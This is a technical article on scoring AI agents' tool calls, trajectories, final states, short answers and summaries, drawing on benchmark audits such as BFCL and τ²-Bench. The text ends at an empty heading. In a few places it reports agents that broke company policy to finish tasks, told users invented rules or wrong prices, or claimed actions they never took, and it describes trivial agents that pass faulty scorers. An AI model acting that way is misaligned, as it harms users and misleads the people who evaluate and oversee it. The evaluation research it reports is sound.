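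Partial credit makes more sense in training. Laskar and colleagues used GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each task (eight here) and learns from how their rewards differ. If all eight get 0, there is no difference to learn from. A model that gets a certain call right one time in 20 would fail all eight attempts about two times in three (0.95⁸ = 0.66). With partial credit, an attempt with the right function and two correct arguments still scores higher than one with the wrong function.

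It isn't clear how much partial credit helps in practice. Laskar and colleagues describe two earlier projects that also trained models with GRPO. ToolRL scored the format, the tool and the arguments separately, while Nemotron-Tool-N1 gave a reward only for a fully correct call in a valid format. Both reported better results than supervised fine-tuning in many of their comparisons. Laskar and colleagues also built a strict version of their own reward, but their main results all use partial credit, so those results don't show which version works better.

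The evaluation used exact match, which requires every reference call to be right. This version treats `amount="150"` as equal to `amount=150`, whereas BFCL's checker rejects the string as the wrong type. Two papers that report the percentage of exactly correct calls can therefore use different criteria for a correct call.

Before any training, their six models scored between 42% and 46% on Glaive, even though the largest has over 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. On xLAM they scored between 66% and 78%. A strict score that barely rises with model size may be limited by something else, such as faulty references or correct arguments that the scorer rejects. The revised checker's 88% for GPT-5.3-chat on Glaive is consistent with this, but it comes from a different model and a different selection of the data.

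An average of partial scores can also hide how many calls are usable. Suppose two agents each place 100 orders, and each order has four arguments. The first agent gets one argument wrong in every order, while the second gets 75 orders fully right and every argument wrong in the other 25. Both have an average argument score of 0.75, but a strict score, which counts only fully correct orders, is 0% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

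The first agent may have a single fault that is easy to fix, such as always selling instead of buying, but this can't be seen from the strict score. It would be clear from the accuracy of each named argument, which would be 0% for the order type and 100% for the other three. These four figures are more useful than their average and come from the same comparison.

Another option is to record the step at which each call first fails. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for six small models. Its scorer checks in turn whether the function is among the tools shown to the model, whether the arguments fit the function's schema, and whether the user's request supports the values. On questions from BFCL, the models did worst on the values, with a pass rate of 50%. On another dataset, Tool-Call-Data, they did worst on the schema, with a pass rate of 48%. The overall pass rate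 was about 43% on both datasets, so a single score would have hidden this difference. Garimella and colleagues suggest constraining the output to the schema to reduce schema errors, but this would do little to prevent unsupported values.

Their check on values doesn't use a reference. When an agent takes several steps, a scorer may have to search the results of earlier tool calls as well as the user's request. The price in the stock order, for example, came from an earlier tool call and appears nowhere in the request. They give no partial credit for a number that is nearly right, which is appropriate when an agent orders 1,500 shares instead of 150.

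The error messages in Llama Stack's code contain most of this information, because the checker stops at the first problem and labels it as a wrong function name, a missing argument, a wrong type or a wrong value. A developer can count those labels and still use the strict score to decide whether a call passes. If a training method needs partial credit, the reward can still be 0 whenever a critical argument is wrong, such as an `order_type` that would place the opposite trade.

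## Scoring several calls and the result they leave

The stock order comes from a longer BFCL conversation in which the user also asks the agent to put Omega Industries on a watchlist. Suppose the user makes both requests at once and the agent already knows the symbol. The reference trajectory then has three calls:

```
add_to_watchlist(stock="OMEG")
get_stock_info(symbol="OMEG")
place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)
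```

The last two calls must come in this order, because `get_stock_info` returns the price that `place_order` needs. The watchlist call depends on neither and could come at any point.

### Matching the whole trajectory

ADK has three match types for trajectories. EXACT accepts only a trajectory identical to the reference. IN_ORDER requires every reference call to appear in the reference's order but allows other calls in between. ANY_ORDER also allows other calls and ignores order. Here is how they score three runs that differ slightly from the reference:

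| Run | Acceptable? | EXACT | IN_ORDER | ANY_ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the price before adding the stock to the watchlist | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up the symbol again after the watchlist call | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Places the same order twice | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |

EXACT rejects two good runs, and both looser types accept a run that buys 300 shares instead of 150. They would also accept a run that sold everything else in the account, because they only check that the expected calls are present. ANY_ORDER also accepts a run that places the order before looking up the price, in which case the correct price was a guess.

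Each turn scores 1 or 0, and ADK averages the turns in a test case, so a five-turn conversation with one bad turn scores 0.8. If a developer lowers the threshold to 0.8 to tolerate harmless differences, the conversation could pass even if the bad turn placed an order twice.

The agentevals package from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a "subset" mode that rejects calls beyond those in the reference. On its own, this mode would pass an agent that made no calls. The "unordered" mode requires the same calls in any order. It accepts the first run in the table and rejects the third, but it also rejects the harmless symbol lookup.

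The second and third runs differ in what the extra call does, and none of these modes takes that into account. A developer can account for it by marking which tools change something. In the stock task, the scorer would then require exactly one `add_to_watchlist` call and one `place_order` call, both with the right arguments, and ignore extra lookups. This rule scores all three runs correctly.

### Pairing calls one to one

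Some scorers give a trajectory partial credit. Google Cloud defines trajectory precision as the number of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference, divided by the number of calls the agent made. Taken literally, this definition gives the run with two purchases a precision of 4/4, because the order appears in the reference and both copies count as matches. The run with the extra symbol lookup gets 3/4.

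One-to-one pairing avoids this problem by letting each reference call count only once. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe a library called AuditKIT that works this way:

```
precision = pairs / calls the agent made
recall    = pairs / calls in the reference
```

Both runs now have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1. The duplicate order no longer scores higher than the lookup, but it doesn't score lower either.

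Pairing is harder when a call could match more than one reference call. AuditKIT has an optional setting that accepts a call if it contains every argument in the reference, even if it has others too. Suppose the reference asks for two transaction histories, and the agent requests them in the opposite order:

```
Reference A: get_transaction_history()
Reference B: get_transaction_history(start_date="2026-01-01")

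Agent 1:     get_transaction_history(start_date="2026-01-01")
Agent 2:     get_transaction_history()
```

Under this setting, A can pair with either of the agent's calls, but B can pair only with the first. A greedy method goes through the reference in order and takes the first match it finds. It pairs A with Agent 1 and leaves B unmatched. The recall is therefore 0.5, even though the agent made both calls.

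AuditKIT uses maximum bipartite matching, which finds the largest possible number of pairs. When A has taken B's only possible partner, Agent 1, the algorithm moves A to Agent 2 and pairs B with Agent 1, which gives a recall of 1. Longer lists may need a chain of such moves, and the algorithm stops when no chain would add a pair.

Arora and colleagues examined the code of several other scorers and found greedy pairing in BFCL, agentevals and DeepEval. Greedy pairing makes no difference when arguments must be strictly equal, because any two calls that match the same reference call are then interchangeable. It can matter when a scorer accepts several values for an argument, as BFCL does.

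Order-sensitive partial credit has a different problem, which is that it can score a repeated purchase above a harmless reordering. Pydantic's evaluation library for Python uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but over calls instead of words. The harmlessly reordered run in the table shares two calls in order with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.67. The run that buys twice shares all three and gets 0.86.

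A plain list also doesn't show which calls the model issued together. If the agent sent `get_stock_info` and `place_order` in one response, it chose the price before the lookup returned, but the list of calls would still be identical to the reference. AuditKIT can detect this because its references group calls by response, and a separate score falls when a model combines calls that the reference keeps apart.

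Many tasks also have several valid routes. Agarwal and colleagues describe calculating sales tax for three cities, where the three calls don't depend on each other, so all six orders are correct. AuditKIT lets a developer list alternative routes and scores the run against the closest one. Arora and colleagues call the resulting score optimistic because the scorer picks the route after seeing what the agent did. Listing routes also becomes impractical when an agent can make a mistake, read the error message and try again.

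### Checking the final state

A state check accepts any route that leads to the right result. The scorer needs a simulated environment, such as a brokerage account with made-up data, and works in four steps:

1. Set the environment to a fixed initial state.
2. Run the reference calls and save the final state.
3. Reset the environment and run the agent's calls.
4. Compare the two final states.

In the stock task, the saved state has OMEG on the watchlist and one new order for 150 shares. The reordered run and the run with the extra lookup both produce this state. The run with two purchases leaves a second order in the account, so it fails.

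BFCL scores its multi-turn tasks in this way. Agarwal and colleagues explain that it also requires every result returned by the reference calls to appear among the results of the model's calls. This requirement covers lookups, which leave the state unchanged. In the stock task, the agent would have to retrieve the price as well as place the order.

Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on 1,490 of these turns. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of the correct turns included at least one failed call. References normally contain no failed calls, so EXACT would have rejected every correct turn that included one.

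Those percentages may overstate how often models needed to recover from an error. The test software required a tool call in every response, so seven of the eight models typically kept making calls until they reached the limit of 21. Some of those calls may have failed after the work was done. Kimi-K2.5 could stop by itself and typically made three calls per turn. Its figure of 17.5%, or about one correct turn in six, is probably a better guide to normal use.

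BFCL gives credit for recovery only within a turn. A conversation passes only if every turn passes, so an agent that makes a mistake in one turn and repairs it in the next still fails.

### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with those of human experts. Three annotators reviewed the full record of each run, including the request, the calls and their results, the changes in state and the final reply. They decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted and resolved disagreements among themselves. The benchmark's verdict differed from theirs in 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

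| Benchmark | Main scoring method | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST matching and state check | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | State check and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The auditors looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks. The benchmark marked 25 of the runs as failed, 20 of them for a state mismatch. Some of those 20 were real failures in which the agent had left out a required action. Others were false fails, caused by differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the task, or by a run that ended before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 were false fails.

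They also found that BFCL sometimes compared whole objects when only some fields mattered. An order in the stock account might have a number and a time as well as a symbol, price and amount. If the comparison included the time, an agent that placed the correct order one second later than the reference would fail.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer service agents in conversations with a simulated user. It describes four kinds of check, which cover the database, the information given to the user, required actions, and other requirements written in ordinary language. In the Retail tasks, the auditors found eight false fails and three false passes. The false fails came from checks on the reply, as in Task 7, or from the database hash, a short code calculated from the database's contents. Comparing hashes is fast, but it only shows that something differs, not whether the difference is a wrong refund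 or an unimportant note.

One of the false passes was Task 10, in which the user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, so the database did not change. The run passed because the expected final state was also unchanged and no other check required the return. The reference seems as much at fault as the method. If the agent should have made the returns, the expected state should have included them, and the run would then have failed the same comparison.

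The audit's error rates are only rough estimates. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested one agent model per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three, and the scorers could be more or less accurate on another model's mistakes. They don't report how often the annotators agreed before resolving their differences. The review took 10.8 minutes of annotator time per task, which is less than four minutes each if all three read every record. They don't divide BFCL's 40 errors into false passes and false fails, so it isn't clear whether its scores are too high or too low. They also list Task 7, which is about flight reservations, under Retail, and they present their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as an improvement on the four they audited.

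Even so, the specific faults are easy to verify, and other work has found similar ones. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. In a task about optimising a database query, the scorer required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, although the instructions never mentioned this. The maintainers kept the requirement and added it to the instructions.

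### Deciding what to compare

Comparing fewer fields prevents some false fails but can cause false passes. If the scorer checked only for one correct order in the stock account, it would miss the second purchase. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking exactly what the task states and accepting every solution that satisfies it. This is good advice for a task such as the database query, but it could let a duplicate stock purchase pass, because few users would think to tell an agent not to buy the shares twice.

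It is safer to compare the whole state field by field and ignore only a short list of fields that can vary, such as order numbers and times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark for business agents that reports differences between databases field by field. Its examples of errors to catch include duplicate support tickets and unintended changes to insurance cover. Listing the fields that differ also makes false fails easier to find.

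*DocOps* (2026), which covers agents that edit documents, provides some evidence that such a check can be broad without rejecting many correct results. Its developers damaged content that should have stayed the same in 36 tasks, and the scorer detected the damage in 34. In a separate comparison with human verdicts, the scorer agreed on 122 of 128 decisions, with three false passes and three false fails.

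The expected state needs checking too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) includes a review prompt for rejecting any reference that contains an action company policy forbids or the database makes impossible, such as paying with a gift card that can't cover the price. Running the reference calls would reveal some of the impossible actions, but a call that violates policy may run without any error.

Running an agent that does nothing is another easy way to test a scorer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench and 6% on the retail tasks. In some airline tasks, the agent should refuse to refund a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is the same as the initial one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test in a system that writes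 scorers automatically. If a new scorer passes an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state, the system writes another scorer.

In the refund task, a proper refusal and no response at all leave the database in the same state, so even a better state comparison can't distinguish them. The scorer also has to check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the user that it wasn't refundable.

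### When the route matters

An agent can also reach the right state by improper means, such as refunding the right order without confirming the customer's identity. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They used GPT-5 to judge each run on criteria that included following the company's policy, reporting data accurately and respecting the user's wishes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successful runs had at least one violation.

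Removing those runs lowered Mistral's success rate on the retail tasks from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead. The researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This supports the violations the judge reported but doesn't show how many it missed.

In the airline cases, however, actions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's errors. Most of the others were in what the agent told the user, such as an invented rule or a wrong price, and matching the tool calls would not have caught them.

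Checks on an agent's steps can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench run that received full marks from the benchmark but only 85 out of 100 from AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's procedure, partly because the agent didn't fetch the reservation again after cancelling it. Fetching it again can reveal a cancellation that failed silently, but this step came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted. A developer who wants to enforce such a step should first put it in the agent's instructions.

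### Choosing between calls and state

If developers can run the calls safely and the environment records the result, they should use the state check to decide whether the task succeeded. Zhang and colleagues do this in their scorers and use the trajectory only for requirements that the state can't show, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, whereas the database shows whether the booking still exists.

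| Requirement | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting change | Final state | One new order for 150 shares and no other trades |
| An action that leaves no trace | The call and its result | The agent looked up the current price |
| A forbidden route | A rule about the calls, which can fail a run with the right final state | No order before the price lookup returns |
| A change that the developer can't test safely | Exact match on calls that change something, with extra lookups allowed | One `place_order` call with the right arguments |

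The last row applies to much of the data that Agarwal and colleagues used, because they couldn't run calls to thousands of tools, many of them private. Arora and colleagues treat agreement with reference calls as a diagnostic and record the outcome as unknown when there is no state to check. A developer with no state to check can still use call matching to detect changes in an agent's behaviour, but should report the result as agreement with the reference, not as task success.

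When a task has several requirements, a run should pass only if it meets all of them.

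## Checking names, numbers and short answers in free text

Some requirements concern what the agent tells the user, such as the price in its report, and a state check can't test them. The usual procedure for checking a fact in free text has three steps:

1. Extract the fact from the reply.
2. Normalise it, for example by converting a date to year, month and day.
3. Compare it with a list of accepted forms.

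Extraction is easiest if the developer asks the agent to give each fact in a separate field as well, such as `price: 457.23`. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* mentions a set of maths problems whose scorer assumes that answers start with "Answer:". According to the paper, a wrong format is a real failure only if the task specified the format.

In plain prose, the scorer also has to work out which fact each value belongs to. The report "I bought 457.23 OMEG shares for you at 150 dollars each" contains both correct numbers but swaps them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes that the model attach a tag to each number that links it to one entry in the data. The scorer treats any untagged number as unverified. A simpler method is to look for the number shortly before the word "shares", although this would miss the quantity in "I bought 150 of them".

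### Three measures on one date

Suppose a user asks when a flight leaves, and the reference is "15 June 2026". The table compares exact match, token-level F1 and substring search. Token-level F1 is SQuAD's more lenient score and, like ROUGE-1, it counts shared words. Substring search passes any reply that contains the reference.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Substring search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
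| 15 June 2026 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| June 15, 2026 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | Fail |
| 2026-06-15 | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | Fail |
| Your flight leaves on 15 June 2026. | Yes | 0 | 0.60 | Pass |
| 15 July 2026 | No | 0 | 0.67 | Fail |
| It moved from 15 June 2026 to 15 July 2026. | No | 0 | 0.46 | Pass |

Exact match rejects three of the four correct replies. F1 gives a reply with the wrong month a higher score than a full sentence with the right date, so no threshold can accept the correct reply and reject the wrong one. The third reply scores 0 because SQuAD's normalisation deletes the hyphens, which leaves the single token "20260615".

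A scorer that parses dates would accept the first four replies and reject the fifth. The last reply contains two dates, so the scorer needs another rule. It could reject any reply that mentions a different date, but this would also reject a correct reply that mentions when the user booked.

Parsing can be ambiguous. "6/7/2026" is 7 June to an American reader and 6 July to a British one, so the developer has to specify the convention. A reply can also be too vague. *RENDER* (2026), which evaluates the memory of language models, accepts "Jan 2024" for "January 2024" but rejects an answer that leaves out required detail, so "June 2026" would fail if the user needed the day.

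### Substring search and extra text

Substring search is common in tests of agents. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a check called `must_include` that passes a reply if the reference appears anywhere in it (*WebChoreArena*, 2025). WebArena uses this check for 176 tasks and exact match for only 45 (*Surfer 2*, 2025).

A check that only looks for the right name ignores the rest of the reply. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A reply that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, passes because it contains Fitzgerald's name, even though it doesn't answer the question.

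An agent could also pass by listing everything it can find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that printed the whole database would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench.

One defence is a list of phrases that the reply must not contain. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, uses this kind of check. It can wrongly fail a correct reply that mentions a wrong value in order to reject it, as in "708 dollars, not 1,628". *TimeWarp*'s developers looked for such cases when they tested their scorers.

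### Numbers, units and rounding

Substring search can match the wrong number because one number can contain another. If the correct amount is 708 dollars, the word-boundary scorer in the table requires that no letter or digit touch "708" on either side.

| Amount in the reply | Correct? | Raw substring | Word boundaries | Parsed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $708 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $1708 | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
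| $1,708 | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $708.50 | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| seven hundred and eight dollars | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass, if the parser reads number words |

With word boundaries, a search for "708" rejects "1708" but accepts "1,708", because the comma counts as a boundary. Commas also cause false fails, since a search for "1628" doesn't find "1,628". The scorer should remove thousands separators and read each number whole. It should remove only commas that separate groups of three digits, or "rows 12,15" would become "rows 1215". *TimeWarp*'s scorer parses forms such as "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen", and requires exact equality unless a task allows a tolerance.

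Units have to be part of the comparison. A price of 45,723 cents is the same as 457.23 dollars, but 457.23 euros is not.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* lists four rules for comparing numbers after converting them to the same unit. The first three accept numbers that are equal, that match after rounding to a fixed number of decimals, or that match after the scorer expands a scale word such as "K" for thousand. The fourth allows a tolerance only if the reply includes a qualifier such as "about". Requiring the qualifier seems sensible for the price in the stock report, because a user could take "460 dollars" without "about" to be the exact price.

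Rounding both numbers to the nearest dollar makes 456.51 match 457.49, although they are almost a dollar apart, while 457.49 no longer matches 457.51. Rounding only the reference, to as many decimals as the reply has, is better. For a price of 457.23, this accepts "457.2" and "457" but rejects "457.3". The number of shares should match exactly.

### Names and aliases

A person, company or place may have several correct names. In the stock report, the accepted forms would include "OMEG" and "Omega Industries". Short forms need word boundaries, because a case-insensitive search for "IL", the abbreviation for Illinois, would also match the word "will".

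Partial names are harder to check. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* treats rejecting "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci" as the painter of the Mona Lisa as a scorer's error, but *RENDER*'s rules reject "John" for "John Smith". Both are reasonable, because few readers would misunderstand "Leonardo" in that answer, while "John" could refer to almost anyone.

A general rule about shared words can't tell which short forms of a name are acceptable. *RENDER* also has a simpler scorer that passes a reply if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so it would accept "John". A separate list of aliases for each question can include "Leonardo" and leave out "John". The developer should also check each alias against the other names in the data. If users could also buy shares in Omega Foods, "Omega" alone would be a poor alias for Omega Industries.

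### A wrong reference in τ²-Bench

Even a good matcher can fail a correct answer if the reference is wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe an example from Task 7 of τ²-Bench, in which a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly answered 708 dollars. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state, but the run failed because the check required "1628" in the reply, a total that included the reservations the user was cancelling.

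The task had a wrong reference and a brittle test, and a better matcher would have fixed only the test. It would find 1628 in "$1,628", but it would still reject 708. It could even make the task worse. If the original check didn't remove commas, it would have rejected the wrong total written as "$1,628", and the better matcher would accept it.

Changing the reference to 708 would let the correct answer pass. But the raw search would then also accept "$1,708", so both the reference and the search need to be fixed.

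*TimeWarp* reports this kind of fault, which its researchers found while writing scorers for 231 tasks. They compared the references with the websites' contents and corrected five references. Each scorer then had to accept the reference and three correct replies in other formats, and reject three wrong replies that were nearly right. It also had to reject the references for other tasks, which would expose a scorer that accepted almost anything. Language models drafted and criticised the scorers, and the researchers reviewed the cases the models flagged.

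The finished scorers covered 229 of the 231 tasks and agreed with an LLM judge on 99.87% of the runs used for comparison. This agreement is good evidence that the matching works, but not that the reference answers are right, because the judge was given the same ones.

### How often exact match rejects correct answers

Two studies from 2023 measured the problem on the models of that time. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about images with one reference each, compared exact match with human judgement. They agreed on 68% of answers, and every disagreement was a correct answer that exact match had rejected. This was despite looser rules for numbers, one of which let numbers over 100 be off by one. (Applied to the stock order, that rule would accept 151 shares for 150.)

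*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) examined why exact match rejected correct answers on NQ-open, a set of questions from Google searches. In 50.3% of these cases, the answer had the same meaning as the reference but different wording. Another 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, which is also the problem with Task 7. Three more flexible scorers, two of them language models, accepted most of the reworded answers but did little better than exact match where the question or reference was faulty.

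*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more recent measurement, using questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represents an artist. The researchers told three models to reply with only the name and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. An LLM judge labelled the answers that didn't match exactly, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand, half acceptances and half rejections. They weighted the results to estimate the totals.

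For the marriage questions, 669 answers matched exactly, and an estimated 2,757 others were also correct. Exact match therefore accepted 19.5% of the correct answers. It accepted 18.6% for manufacturers, 35.0% for authors and 39.6% for record labels.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The study seems to count each distinct wording once, because it has only about 315,000 answers to the marriage questions, and full sampling would give over a million. Under that method, a model that gave the reference answer 900 times and a longer version of the name once would have one match and one false fail.

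Exact match was also at least 98% accurate on all four kinds of question, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. A scorer that rejected everything would have done almost as well. High accuracy can therefore hide a high rate of false fails, so a developer should separately report how many correct answers the scorer rejects.

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested newer models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which can't be answered from the passage. On the answerable questions, 888 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 599 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed exact match. An LLM judge found that 35.5% of Claude's failed answers and 41.2% of Gemini's had the same meaning as a reference answer. By this estimate, exact match wrongly rejected Claude's answers to about 6% of the answerable questions and Gemini's answers to about 5%.

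The estimate depends heavily on the judge's task. When given the passage and the question instead of the references, the judge accepted 95.3% of Claude's rejected answers and 94.0% of Gemini's. Some answers may have been correct but more or less detailed than the reference. No human checked the judge's decisions, so the true rate of false fails is uncertain.

Sekharan and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, on 87,000 SQuAD examples. Its exact match score rose from 56.9% to 90.9%, above Claude's 85.2%. Its lead came entirely from answerable questions, as Claude was better at recognising unanswerable ones. The small model had probably learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer, which matters little to someone who wants the information.

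Differences in style could also affect comparisons between agents. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) reports that a new agent design beat an older one on exact match in 16 of 24 comparisons. Such a result is more convincing if both designs give their final answers in the same format.

Some correct answers fail only because their characters differ from the reference. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, marked "the entire limb" wrong because the reference was `entire_limb`, and rejected "2-6" when a model wrote it with a longer dash. The scorer should replace underscores with spaces and convert all dashes to one form, rather than delete punctuation, which would turn the range 2-6 into 26.

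### False fails in web tasks

Short answers are also part of many web tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failed runs of GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks under four settings. They found 47 successes that the benchmark had missed, and counting these raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Strict string matching caused some of the misses. Others involved checks on the state of a website or the way the agent stopped, and the paper doesn't give a count for each cause.

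The scorer's errors also distorted a comparison between two settings. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 seemed to reduce the number of successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so the errors had caused most of the apparent drop.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports a similar problem in a small sample. Five of 23 WebArena runs marked as failures had succeeded, including one in which the agent correctly listed five book recommendations. In AssistantBench, which compares answers found on the open web with a reference, the audit found no false fails among 23 runs, although five tasks were broken for other reasons. Neither audit checked for false passes, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* did so for WebArena and estimated that faults in its checks inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. WebArena's false passes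 and false fails therefore partly offset each other.

Exact match is a useful first check for short answers, because an answer that matches a correct reference is almost always correct. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) accepts exact matches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and sends only the remaining answers to a language model. Adding parsers for dates and numbers between these two stages would leave fewer answers for the language model to judge.

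## Scoring summaries with ROUGE

A developer can check the price and the number of shares in a reply exactly, but these checks don't cover the rest of the text, which may be most of a long summary. Lin designed ROUGE to score summaries, and researchers still rely on overlap scores like it. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) found that most studies of systems that describe program code in plain language use such scores.

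### One added word

Suppose the stock order went through, but the agent reports, "Your order for 150 shares of Omega Industries was not placed at $457.23." This is the reference with "not" added. If the user believes the report, they might buy the shares again.

The report has 14 tokens, including all 13 tokens of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 13 / (14 + 13) = 0.96. ROUGE-L is also 0.96 because the shared words are in the same order. The only word pair in the reference that the report lacks is "was placed", so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 11 / (13 + 12) = 0.88. The agent's correct paraphrase had a ROUGE-1 of 0.48.

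A threshold has to be 0.48 or lower to accept the paraphrase and above 0.96 to reject the false report, so no threshold can do both. Longer texts make the problem worse, because adding one word to a reference of n tokens gives a ROUGE-1 of 2n / (2n + 1), which is 0.995 for a 100-word summary. Even a threshold of 0.99 would accept the extra "not" in any text of 50 tokens or more, and it would reject almost every paraphrase.

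### What the settings change

ROUGE has several settings, and each one changes the scores. The correct report does not score higher than the false one under any of the settings in the table.

| Setting | Correct paraphrase | Report with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-S, F1 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
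| ROUGE-1, F1, with stemming | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-1, F1, without common words | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1, F1, best of two references | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-1, F1, average of two references | 0.65 | 0.73 |

ROUGE-S, another variant listed by Rudd and colleagues, counts pairs of words that occur in the same order, with any gap between them. Studies differ on which variant is best. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of news summaries in which ROUGE-1 agreed least with human judgement and ROUGE-4 agreed most. ROUGE-3 did best in another study, on scientific articles, and ROUGE-1 did best in a third, on different data. Long n-grams are a poor choice for short replies. For example, the correct stock report shares no run of four words with its reference, so its ROUGE-4 would be 0.

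Recall suits tasks where the summary has a fixed length and the main risk is leaving something out, but adding "not" to a summary doesn't lower its recall. F1 is the safer default for replies of any length, although here it lowers the false report's score by only 0.04.

Some programs remove common words such as "of" and "was" before counting. Lists of these words often include "not", and removing it makes the false report identical to the reference. Stemming is less risky. It prevents a mismatch between "purchase" and "purchased" but doesn't help with "bought" and "placed".

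### References and length

Correct paraphrases benefit most from extra references. The second reference used earlier, "You bought 150 shares of OMEG at 457.23 each", raises the correct report's score from 0.48 to 0.82. But when the score is the best across all references, adding more can never lower the score of a wrong output, so a wrong output that already passes will still pass.

Comparing references with each other can show whether a threshold is realistic. The two stock references share six tokens and have a ROUGE-1 of 0.52 against each other. Under ADK's default threshold of 0.8, an agent that produced one of them would fail if the test listed only the other. *References Matter* (2025) makes this comparison on whole datasets by scoring each human-written summary against the others for the same text. It also ranks the same systems 100 times with a single reference and measures how well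 the rankings agree. A developer who has several references per task can run both checks before relying on the scores.

The references may also contain things that a good summary should leave out. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used XL-Sum, a set of BBC articles with summaries by the articles' authors. In an earlier manual review, 37% of the English summaries contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. A model that kept strictly to the article would lose ROUGE points for each such detail. In the paper's own tests, which used a language model to check the facts, all of the summarisation systems were more consistent with the articles than the references were.

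Length limits the score even when every word of the reference is present. If the reference has m tokens and the output has n, with n at least as large as m, the highest possible F1 is:

```
highest F1 = 2m / (m + n)
an output can reach threshold t only if n ≤ m × (2 − t) / t
```

To pass at a threshold of 0.8, the output can be at most 1.5 times as long as the reference. At 0.5 it can be three times as long, and at 0.3 nearly six times. An agent that repeated the stock reference exactly and then added the seven words "Let me know if you need more" would score 0.79 and fail ADK's default test.

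Length can also distort comparisons with simple baselines. In *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023), summaries made of an article's first three sentences scored 0.12 to 0.13 lower on one dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a baseline that could take a different number of sentences. A new system could seem much better than the three-sentence baseline just by writing summaries of a more suitable length.

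### Different software, different scores

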